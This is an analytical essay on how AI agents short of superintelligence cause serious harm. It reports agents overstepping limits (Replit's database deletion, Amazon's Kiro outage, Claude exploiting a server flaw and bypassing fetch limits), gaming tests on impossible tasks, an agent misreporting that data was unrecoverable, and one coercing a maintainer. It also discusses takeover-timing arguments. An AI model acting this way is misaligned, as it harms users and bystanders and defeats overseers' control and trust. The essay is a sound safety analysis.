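# Damaging AI incidents before superintelligence: how systems of intermediate capability cause serious harm, and what warns of it

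## How AI short of superintelligence could do serious harm

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Much of the literature on AI risk concerns what such a system might do if its goals conflicted with human ones. An intermediate-capability system, by contrast, can do serious damage by its own actions but could not overpower human institutions, so people who noticed the damage could still stop it. The concern is that these systems will do serious unintended harm during the transition from today's AI to superintelligence because they exceed their authority or pursue the wrong goal.

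The systems in question are mostly agents, which are AI models that work through many steps on their own, using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent acts on its own errors directly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, agents' failures can cause more harm than those of systems that only write text, because a person may have no chance to step in.

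### What the harm depends on

To wipe a server, an AI agent must be able to write a working command, but it needs no exceptional skill, only an account with the right to run that command. The harm an agent can do therefore depends heavily on things outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three: how critical the surrounding systems are (an energy grid is more critical than a holiday calendar), what channels give the agent access to the world, and what actions its permissions allow. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, use nearly the same list and draw practical advice from it. Researchers do not agree on which abilities make a system dangerous, or at what level, but anyone who deploys an agent can already limit its access to what its task needs.

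The remaining factors are how often the system errs, how many copies run and how fast people notice. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that agents complete ten million runs a day and that one run in a million ends in a serious error, such as the loss of data that nobody can restore. Then

10,000,000 runs a day × 1/1,000,000 errors per run = 10 serious errors a day,

or some 3,650 a year. Few users would call an agent with that record unreliable. A developer who watched a thousand trial runs before release would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing the error even once. And if the next version errs half as often but people use it four times as much, the count rises to twenty a day.

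Slow detection makes this worse. Suppose a system makes ten errors a day. If people catch each one within an hour, then at most moments no error is doing damage. If they take thirty days, about three hundred are doing damage at the same time. This estimate is crude because one error in a hospital may do more harm than a year of lost spreadsheets, and because copies of one model share its flaws, so many errors may occur at once instead of at a steady rate.

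An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or gained unauthorised access. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident, but someone stopped it or it failed by itself. Lead time is the time between the first visible sign of an incident and the harm. Such a sign may appear in the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts or answers.

### Scope errors and goal errors

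In a scope error, the system pursues its assigned task but goes beyond the targets, permissions or methods that its operators allowed. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the last is an old backup that holds the only copy of the passwords to a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four agent products in the example destroyed the backup. They also removed the rubbish, so a capability test would have recorded a success. Qu and colleagues therefore treat the fault as a problem of authorisation, not ability.

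They then built 500 such scenarios and ran about 7,500 trials. In three products that let the agent proceed without asking, it overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 percent of runs, depending on the product and model. In a product designed to stop and ask, the range was 0.2 to 4.5 percent. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 percent depending on the product. Because every scenario contains a planted trap, these rates do not apply to ordinary use, but the comparison between products supports the point about permissions.

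In a goal error, the system pursues something other than what its operators wanted, such as a high score rather than the work the score measures. For example, an agent asked to fix a program so that it passes its tests might delete the failing test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two causes. In goal misspecification, the developer or user states a goal that only approximates the intended one. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

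It is harder to say what counts as a scope error when nobody has stated the scope. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three widely used coding agents maintenance jobs such as clearing out old files. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope, and 132 of these broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the agents' tool outputs. In one case, a user asked for stale files to be removed without saying whose, and the agent proposed deleting another user's files as well. It is hard to say that the agent defied a limit that existed only in the user's head, but the other user would still have lost the files if the deletion had gone ahead.

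Each product also had a permission checker, a second AI model that approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. The checkers approved between 54 and 93 percent of the out-of-scope actions, and stronger checker models brought no consistent improvement. When Yang and colleagues wrote the missing limits into the requests and repeated the jobs, they found no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, they took those limits from the benchmark's answer key, which ordinary users don't have.

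### Reward hacking and impossible tasks

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two kinds. In the first, the score itself is faulty, and the system maximises it through behaviour that the scoring rules allow but the designers would not want. Designers then have to rewrite the score. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but the environment has a flaw that designers have to fix, such as a bug that lets the system skip the challenge. The boundary between the two is fuzzy because the score and the environment together define the task.

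Impossible tasks invite cheating because, when honest work cannot earn the score, a system's only alternative is to stop. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, identifies persistence as the precursor to cheating, because an agent that keeps optimising after the legitimate routes have run out is in effect searching for a loophole.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat on programming tasks. They altered the tests for standard tasks to contradict the written description. If a function should return 4, for example, the altered test might require 5. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76 percent of the tasks in one set. Some models cheated mostly by editing the tests. Others also cheated without editing them, by writing code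 that detected the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

On a harder set, where the tests contradicted one another, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time. Zhong and colleagues then gave the models a way to flag the task for a human and quit. GPT-5's rate fell to 9 percent, so much of its cheating had depended on not having that option. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

Newer models seem to behave better, but the evidence is thin. Zhang gave seven tasks from the same benchmark to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of them altered a protected test unless a forged message gave it permission. With the forged message, GPT-5.6 Sol altered tests in two of seven runs under one set-up, and Gemini did so in one of five under another. Claude Fable never did. No condition had more than seven runs, and a model that alters tests in one run out of five could plausibly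 alter none in seven. Zhang also counted only edits to the tests, whereas Zhong and colleagues caught the subtler tricks too.

AI agents also cheat on tasks that can be completed honestly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven frontier agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, and 57.1 percent of runs counted as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the figure by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had identified as invalid.

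These findings seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, whose agents kept to every limit that the request stated. The results probably differ because agents could finish Yang's tasks within the limits, while in the impossible tasks, obeying the instruction to leave the tests alone kept the agent from getting the score. An agent that edits a test in those tasks makes a scope error, because its operators had forbidden the method, and a goal error, because it pursues the score instead of the repair.

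### Degrees of lost control

Loss of control means that people cannot fully direct, correct or stop an AI system, or cannot do so at all. The term can cover anything from a nuisance to human extinction, and official definitions cover different parts of that range. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that includes an agent that cheats on a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

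Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and selected the twelve scenarios concrete enough to assess. They rated each scenario on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the system from doing more and by halting the process it has already started. From these ratings they derived three degrees.

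- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm but that people can contain easily and cheaply. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure that Stix and colleagues adapted from a 2011 US government assessment of national-level threats and adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
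- **Strict loss of control** covers harm that is total and permanent, above all human extinction.

Eight of the twelve scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None was a deviation, so Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as true loss of control. They place the failures of existing products in this lowest class, such as an agent buying something its user only asked it to price, but they allow that some of these failures may be early signs of something worse.

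The scenarios in the literature rarely gave enough detail to estimate persistence separately, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes. In practice, the scale therefore ranks events by cost. It has no obvious place for a low-cost event that nobody knows how to stop, or for a very costly one that ends within a minute.

Loss-of-control incidents differ in cause as well as size, and different causes call for different responses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an advanced system intentionally works to undermine human control, from accidental loss of control, which results from how people and systems interact. In the accidental case, people may depend on AI for so long that they can no longer manage without it, or many agents may interact too fast for anyone to intervene. An automatic cut-off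 like those on stock exchanges can end an accident, because the trouble stops once the systems are disconnected. But an adversarial system adapts to each measure, so defenders need progressively stronger measures in reserve.

Gruetzemacher designed the distinction for catastrophes, and it fits smaller events less well. For example, an agent that bypasses an access restriction to finish an assigned task defeats a control, but it may not be trying to escape control in general.

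Direct evidence for loss of control through power-seeking AI is still weak. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as deception, self-preservation and reward hacking. They judged this kind of loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence rather than a probability. Most studies pointed towards the danger, but they relied on artificial settings, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so its findings may be out of date.

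### Slow and fast transitions

A transition is slow if it takes years, with many systems in use along the way, and fast if it takes weeks or months. Older writing usually calls the transition "takeoff" and draws the lines elsewhere. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for decades or centuries and "fast" for minutes to days. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even his slow case would be far faster than anything in modern economic history. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano traces the disagreement about takeoff speed mostly to what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. He expects weaker systems to have already transformed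 the world by then.

A slow transition to superintelligence adds to the risk in one way, but it also reduces it by giving people more failures to learn from. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses its textbook to give the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules: developers who discover one can fix it in the next version, and a slow transition would let them keep fixing failures this way. Some failures might even be warning shots, incidents short of catastrophe that reveal a larger danger in time to act on it, though whether they would come early enough is disputed. People could also look for indicators, observable conditions whose change makes a damaging incident more likely in the near future.

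But in a slow transition, people also widely use and rely on flawed systems for longer. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, acknowledges the benefit of having early systems to experiment on, but points out that when abilities grow gradually, researchers may take each small step without reassessing the risk, whereas a single dramatic threshold would attract scrutiny.

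*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes a fictional scenario in which learning from problems goes wrong. Companies train their AI systems against each problem they find, and the number of known problems falls. Managers take the decline as proof of safety, but the number would also fall if the systems had only become better at not getting caught. Meanwhile, customers hand over more and more work to the systems.

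Relying on AI also makes people worse at catching errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to find tumours without AI had dropped by about 6 percent three months after AI support was introduced. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Both effects are modest and come from narrow settings, but they suggest that people may take longer to notice errors as AI use grows, whereas the example of ten errors a day assumed that this time was fixed.

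### Christiano's account of a gradual failure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is the classic description of an AI failure without a sudden takeover. Christiano doubts that failure will look like the stereotype of a malicious machine catching its makers off guard, and instead describes a failure in two parts.

Part one argues that trial and error works well for any goal that can be measured quickly. It can show what persuades a voter, but not whether the voter should be persuaded. Machine learning widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for whatever improves the measured result. In its scenario, a police force that relies on such systems reduces complaints, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding information and creating a false sense of security. Companies raise profits,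 eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

For a while people spot these problems and choose better measures. The flag-for-a-human option in Zhong and colleagues' experiment is one such repair, and it worked on some models. But as the system grows more complicated, the repairs also need to be automated, and the automation again pursues something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really are getting richer. This is a goal error on the scale of a society, and it can happen even if no single AI system can overpower anyone.

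Part two concerns systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well because doing so would gain it more influence. Christiano is unsure how often training would produce such systems. One reason to worry is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few would match what developers intended. But developers improve their systems through small changes, and might get the goal roughly right before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to be effective.

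Such systems would be hard to remove, because promoting the ones that seem well behaved also rewards those that only appear to be. They would stay useful until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, perhaps in a war or after a natural disaster. Then they would stop cooperating. In Gruetzemacher's terms, the scenario shifts from accidental to adversarial loss of control, though Christiano sees no clear line between a measure that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing it.

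The reward-hacking experiments show the mechanism of part one on a small scale. Part two has little evidence beyond the laboratory studies that Uuk and colleagues found only weakly persuasive. Christiano concedes that any precise picture of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. The account also depends on a transition slow enough for AI to be in use throughout the economy. If the transition were fast enough, Christiano expects much the same problems to arise inside a single AI laboratory.

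## Would damaging failures come before a takeover attempt?

Christiano's gradual failure would give people years of visible trouble before anything became irreversible. Other writers thought AI systems might look safe right up to a takeover attempt, meaning a deliberate bid by an AI system to overpower human institutions, and that the first attempt would succeed. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay posted before the incidents of July 2026, associates this older view especially with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak because that is its best strategy, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win. Its good behaviour before that point would be poor evidence of safety, since a safe AI would act the same way.

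### The narrow-window argument

In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) imagined an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that escapes, tries to take over the world, and gets as far as North Korea before people stop it. Such an event would frighten nearly everyone, but Kokotajlo thought it improbable. Few systems would ever be strong enough to do frightening damage but weak enough to fail, because that range of ability is narrow. A system within it would also probably realise it could fail and wait until it was stronger.

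Kokotajlo allowed for exceptions. A system with little to gain from waiting might attempt a takeover with a 1 percent chance of success, get part of the way and fail. Kokotajlo gave something like this a probability of about 5 percent. A commenter suggested that a badly designed AI might not understand that it runs on a physical machine, and so might do great damage and then destroy the computers it depends on. The commenter gave this a probability of 2 to 10 percent.

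These numbers are low largely because of how Kokotajlo defined a warning shot. An event counted only if it changed the minds of more than half of the people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI at the time. The definition depends on how people respond, so a damaging failure could occur without counting. One commenter replied that an event might never meet this standard, and predicted plenty of lesser trouble, such as AI employees that embezzle, assistants that threaten their users and AI soldiers that desert. The commenter gave only a 10 to 20 percent chance to every AI system wanting to take over, in which case a failed takeover would be the only frightening thing anyone could see. Kokotajlo agreed that a series of smaller events could persuade people just as well as one large one, and was much more likely.

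The remaining claim, that no failed takeover attempts would precede a successful one, does not require a sudden jump in ability. A participant in a later forum discussion distinguished three skills: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether you can take over yet. All three could improve smoothly. If systems learned to deceive and to judge their own strength before they could take over, none would try until it could win, and the first attempt anyone saw would succeed. The participant compared this to a mutiny. Sailors planning one keep quiet until enough of the crew is with them, so the captain may see no small mutinies before the real one.

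The analogy to mutinies and coups is fair, but these often fail even though the plotters have strong reasons to wait. There is also little reason to expect AI systems to be good at judging their own strength early on. A system can practise deception in ordinary conversation and see what works, but it can't practise taking over the world, so it has to estimate its chances from theory, without feedback. The narrow-window argument holds only if every system that might want to try makes that estimate well.

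### Why overconfident systems would move first

*The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, a blog post by titotal (2024), disputes this requirement. It is named after a video-game player who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning. Titotal argues that at every known level of intelligence, some people and some AI systems act foolishly some of the time. Brilliant scientists have held absurd beliefs outside their own field, and an AI could likewise be excellent at mathematics but hopeless at geopolitics. If many systems are plotting a takeover, the first to attack will be the one that most underestimates the task.

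To illustrate this, titotal built a simple simulation in which a thousand AI systems secretly want to take over. Each needs ten years of preparation to reach a good chance of victory, say 80 percent. None of them knows this, so each guesses how long it needs, prepares for that long and then attacks. The guesses follow a bell curve centred on the right answer, with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds of them fall between eight and twelve years. The system with the lowest guess attacks first, and over many runs that first attack most often came at about 3.8 years.

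Fewer plotters means fewer extreme guesses. With ten systems, the most likely date of the first attack moved to 7.5 years, though it was still almost always early. With three, an attack after full preparation became a real possibility. The odds are easy to check, because each guess is as likely to be above ten years as below it. The chance that nobody attacks early is therefore

(1/2)³ = 1/8 with three systems, and (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 with ten.

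According to titotal, three plotters are about as likely to attack four or more years early as to attack on time. Under the stated assumptions, the chance of an attack that early is closer to 7 percent, so three plotters are somewhat more dangerous than titotal describes.

Real systems would not all appear on the same day, so in a second simulation developers release them over five years, and the later ones are better at planning and forecasting. The preparation they need falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of their guesses from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came 1.7 years after the start and was 7.6 years premature, because the weaker models were released first and some of them attacked well before they were ready.

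Titotal also found conditions under which the AI side wins. In this simulation, systems are released over fifty years, and the preparation they need falls from 100 years to one. An early system that underestimates its task by thirty years, which is three standard deviations at the start of the simulation, attacks in year 70. But a system released in year 50 needs only one year and forecasts this accurately, so it has already attacked successfully in year 51. If the earliest systems need 70 years instead of 100, the same mistake brings their attack forward to year 40, and the warning comes first again. So the AI side wins when early systems are so far from ready that even the most overconfident are still preparing when a capable one arrives. Titotal considers this possible but unlikely.

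All of this is illustration, as titotal says, and the numbers are invented. Three of the assumptions matter a good deal.

This assumes that the systems' guesses are centred on the truth. If the systems shared a cautious bias and their guesses centred on twenty years, with the same spread, the first attack would most often come at about 13.8 years, well after the point at which it would probably succeed. Titotal addresses a related worry, that AI systems might be very averse to risk, by arguing that not all of them would be and that a system expecting to be replaced has less reason for caution. That is plausible, but it concerns the spread of the guesses and does not help if training pushes all the systems towards caution.

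The simulations also count every early attack as a failure. They don't model the chance of winning after, say, seven and a half years of preparation out of ten, which might be considerable. This weakens the results for ten plotters more than those for a thousand, because with a thousand the first attacker has done less than half of the work. However, even a system that waits for an 80 percent chance of winning loses one time in five, so some attempts would fail even with perfect forecasting.

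Finally, each system makes its own mistake, independently of the others.

Waiting is also risky for an AI planning a takeover, which the treacherous turn argument tends to leave out. People might discover the plan or switch the system off, and a rival AI with other goals might act first. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that developers now retrain and replace their models often, so a model that expects to lose its present goals before it is strong enough to win may make a clumsy attempt while it still can. The essay also notes that AI abilities have turned out to be uneven, so a system that excels at some tasks may overrate itself at others. However, a model confident of passing its goals on to its successor might prefer to wait. The essay does not claim that conspicuous warnings are likely, only that they are likelier than the early writers assumed.

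Titotal accepts that the reasoning fails in one case. If AI went from harmless to unbeatable almost at once, no foolish system would have time to attempt a takeover. Titotal thinks such a leap extremely unlikely, and notes that even then some weaker systems might act before it began.

### If most systems are copies

The AI industry is unlikely to produce many plotting systems that each judge the situation differently. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger predicted in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) that advanced systems would be much alike. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so its owner will run many copies, and most organisations will rent one instead of training their own. Those that do train their own will follow a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use each generation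 of systems to help build the next, which would tend to carry flaws forward.

Hubinger concluded that a warning of deceptive alignment was unlikely. Deceptive alignment means that a system behaves well in training because it is hiding other aims. If the first advanced system were deceptive and its developers missed it, nearly every deployed system would share the flaw. The copies could easily coordinate and would all turn against people at the same time, when people could not recover. The threat of replacement would not force any of them to act early, because the replacement would probably have the same aims.

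The arithmetic shows how much depends on independence. Take 300 systems, each with a 1 percent chance of making a premature attempt. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or about 95 percent.

If all 300 are copies that judge the situation identically, they behave as one system, and the chance of an attempt is 1 percent. Most real cases would lie in between. If the 300 systems fall into ten independent families, and the members of each family judge the situation identically, the chance of at least one attempt is about 10 percent. It would take 69 such families to make an attempt more likely than not.

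If each of 300 systems has a 1 percent chance of making an attempt, the expected number of attempts is three, however similar the systems are. Independent systems will usually produce a few attempts at a time. If the systems are identical, there is a 99 percent chance that none makes an attempt and a 1 percent chance that all 300 act together, which would be closer to the catastrophe itself than to a warning. Similarity among systems therefore makes small failures, which people could learn from, rarer and large failures worse.

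Shared models also weaken titotal's simulation. A thousand running systems built on three models would make closer to three independent judgments than a thousand, and with three, the first attack comes after full preparation one time in eight. Titotal proposes counting successive versions of a model as separate plotters. This is reasonable if each version makes new mistakes, but less so if it inherits the old ones.

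One commenter replying to Hubinger accepted that systems would share their algorithms but expected them to differ in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular job. Two systems could then start from the same base and end up with different aims. Hubinger answered that once a model was general enough, fine-tuning would mostly specify which task to do and would leave any hidden aims unchanged. The commenter also doubted that similarity would make cooperation easy, because humans are very similar to one another and still fail to cooperate, and even exact copies can come into conflict if each wants something for itself.

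Experiments on today's agents suggest that copies of a model share tendencies, but that what each copy does also depends on circumstances and chance. In Qu and colleagues' trials, the same model overstepped its authority far more often in some products than in others, and GPT-5 cheated on only some of Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks. For errors of this kind, 300 copies with a 1 percent failure rate behave much like 300 independent systems, so somebody will probably see a failure. A considered decision about when to seize power might be different, because every copy could reason from the same evidence to the same answer, and experiments on ordinary coding tasks can't settle whether they would.

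The discussion under Hubinger's post also covered what counts as a warning. Hubinger required obvious real-world harm from a deployed model, and expected developers to catch clumsy deceivers in training and not release them. The foolish systems that titotal's argument relies on would then not be deployed. But tests before release can easily miss a rare fault, as in the earlier example of the thousand trial runs.

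A commenter who disagreed with Hubinger put probabilities on four sizes of warning:

| Size of the event | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Some damage, mostly to trust | An assistant falsely says it cannot use a scheduling tool, so that it can keep to its usual method | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI blows up an enemy building and hides the plan from its own users | 60% |
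| Failed takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and humans stop it | 20% |

These are one person's guesses. They assume that AI improves without sudden jumps, and that nobody has solved the problem by the time systems able to do each kind of damage do a significant share of the world's work. Still, the drop from 60 to 20 percent shows that even someone who thought warnings very likely did not expect to see a failed takeover. Much of the apparent disagreement with Kokotajlo comes from the two having different rows of this table in mind.

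### Why a superintelligence would give no warning

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, hold the firmest version of the older view. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down in time, so any disaster that people survive and learn from must come from a much weaker AI.

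This claim is hard to dispute given what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by superintelligence, because if a system wins whenever it tries, nobody will ever see it try and lose. But the claim doesn't cover what weaker systems will do beforehand, and Yudkowsky and Soares are less certain about that than their reputation suggests. They answer the question in their title with "Maybe." They already count several findings as warning signs, including models that cheated on coding problems and models that attempted blackmail or escape in laboratory tests.

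They doubt whether the warning signs will ever become clear. They argue that danger need not grow in proportion to ability, and that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. AI that is still too weak to be a threat may never behave in an unmistakably alarming way. If a weaker AI does cause a disaster, people may blame something specific to that system and draw no conclusion about superintelligence.

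Yudkowsky and Soares's argument moves rather quickly from systems too weak to be dangerous to systems too strong to be stopped. Intermediate-capability systems fall between the two, and how many failures people see from them depends on how long that stage lasts. Suppose developers release a new leading model every three months. If the stage lasts three years, twelve generations of models pass through it, each running in many copies with access to real accounts. If it lasts three weeks, there may be no release during it. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, a slow transition could bring years of damaging failures first.

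Titotal can accept the claim too, because in the Leeroy Jenkins argument the warnings also come from systems too weak to win. The two sides disagree about whether such systems would openly try to seize power, and how soon stronger ones would follow.

### Failures that need no plan

These arguments about waiting concern systems that seek power and must decide when to try to take it. A scope error involves no such decision. The agents that destroyed the password backup were trying to finish their task, and had no larger plan that acting early could jeopardize. If such an agent were better at predicting human reactions, it still would not wait for a better moment, but it might ask for permission first.

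This kind of harm can also occur across a much wider range of capability. Kokotajlo's range runs from the point where a system can do damage frightening enough to change minds about takeover to the point where it can no longer fail. A scope error can do serious damage as soon as a system has access to something valuable, which may be long before it could plan an escape, and a very capable system can still misread its instructions. titotal makes a similar point with examples of well-meaning AI, such as a military drone that mistakes a paintball club for enemy soldiers, or a logistics system that misreads the label on a smallpox sample and sends it to a food laboratory. titotal adds that even a programmable calculator could kill billions if someone connected it to nuclear launch systems.

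Homogeneity also does less to hide these failures. If copies share a bad habit, circumstances will trigger it in some copies before others, and the early cases will be visible because no copy has a reason to conceal them. The exception is a shared trigger, such as a faulty update or an unusual event that reaches every copy on the same day, which would make the copies fail together without having planned it.

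There is a strong case for expecting damaging scope errors before any takeover attempt, at least in a slow transition, and the narrow-window argument doesn't count against it. The case for expecting a failed takeover first is much weaker, because it requires systems that seek power, many independent judgements among them about when to act, and at least one bad mistake in those judgements.

Some goal errors are easy to catch and others are hard. An agent that deletes a failing test may do so openly, which makes it as easy to catch as one that exceeds its permissions. The subtler tricks that Zhong and colleagues caught are harder for a reviewer to spot, and this kind would survive if developers removed only the failures they could see. The commenter who predicted embezzling AI employees similarly expected people to gradually eliminate the other failures until only those involving patient treachery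 were left.

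## Coding and office agents that harmed users and strangers, 2025–2026

By the summer of 2025, AI agents were already causing harm that required no planning. The early cases came from software development, where people had begun giving agents access to live systems, and the victims were the agents' own users. In 2026, agents also acted against outsiders who had never agreed to deal with an AI.

### Replit's deleted database

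Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an application and posting daily about the experience. The application's live database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, and told the agent to ask permission before acting. On the ninth day the agent ran a command that erased the database.

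Lemkin discovered the loss and questioned the agent, which acknowledged breaking the freeze and wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. That explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer whether or not it is true. The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database, but he tried it anyway and recovered the data. A user who believed the agent might have given up and lost the data permanently.

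The agent could reach the live database because Replit did not yet separate it from the copy that developers work on. The freeze was only a written instruction in the conversation, and the software did not enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company then began separating the two databases automatically and announced a mode in which the agent can plan changes without making them.

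The deletion was a scope error, because the agent was still working on Lemkin's application but broke an explicit limit. Lemkin had also complained that the agent filled the application with invented people and hid faults with made-up data. Making up data is closer to a goal error, because fake records make software look finished without making it work.

Yang and colleagues found no out-of-scope actions once they wrote the limits into the request. The Replit case looks like a counterexample, but Lemkin's agent was an older product and worked for days under a growing number of instructions, while theirs did short maintenance jobs. One case can't show which of these differences mattered.

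### The AWS outage and Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025, staff at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, gave Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, a routine bug to fix. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the production environment, the live system that customers use, as the most efficient solution. The service was down for 13 hours. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that escape human control, summarises the incident.

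In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing Amazon employees, identified the agent as Kiro. One employee said that engineers had let the agent work without intervening and that the outage was foreseeable. Amazon replied that the outage had affected a single service, a tool for examining AWS spending, in one region in China.

Amazon also denied that AI was to blame, calling the outage a user error because the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It said that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same outage, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. The company nevertheless added safeguards, including a mandatory second review for access to live systems.

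The two accounts mostly agree on the facts but name different causes. The outage required both the agent's decision to delete and permissions that allowed it. With narrower permissions, the agent's plan would have failed. If an engineer had repaired the bug in place, nobody would have noticed that the permissions were too broad.

This was probably a scope error, though a less clear one than Replit's. The agent was trying to fix the bug and does not seem to have disobeyed an instruction. It had technical permission to delete the system, but any experienced engineer would have assumed that a routine bug did not justify taking down a live service for half a day.

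### The MJ Rathbun agent's attack on a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to speed up matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model broad permissions and tools for personal use. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, rejected the change because the project had reserved that task for human beginners and wanted a person to be responsible for each contribution.

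The agent then searched Shambaugh's record as a contributor and published a blog post that named him and accused him of prejudice and of protecting his position. It posted a link under the rejected change, so Shambaugh found the attack almost immediately. The post damaged a volunteer's reputation, though no system broke and nobody lost data. Such damage is hard to undo because other people can copy a post about a named person, and searches can turn it up years later. The agent later published an apology. The maintainers did not accept its code.

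*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the post as an attempt to coerce the maintainer into reversing the decision, and treats it as a real-world warning sign. The timing fits that reading, but the agent's purpose depends partly on what its operator had told it. An anonymous person later claimed to be the operator, described the project as an experiment with little supervision, and denied ordering the post. The personality description in the agent's instructions told it to hold strong opinions and not to back down.

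The case is therefore unclear. If the operator wanted useful code accepted, the agent made a scope error by attacking the maintainer, a method that was forbidden or would have been if anyone had considered it. If the agent was acting out a stubborn personality at the expense of the work, it made a goal error, which the operator helped cause by describing the wrong thing. If the operator ordered the post, a person used the agent to attack somebody, and it did roughly as it was told. The main witness against this last possibility is anonymous and has an obvious reason to deny it.

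### Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a larger group of cases on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The agents were working for Anthropic itself, either in tests or on staff projects. The tasks described were mundane, such as filling in web pages or collecting statistics. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

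Anthropic sorted the behaviour into four kinds. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool.

The case that drew the most attention involved a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was supposed to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

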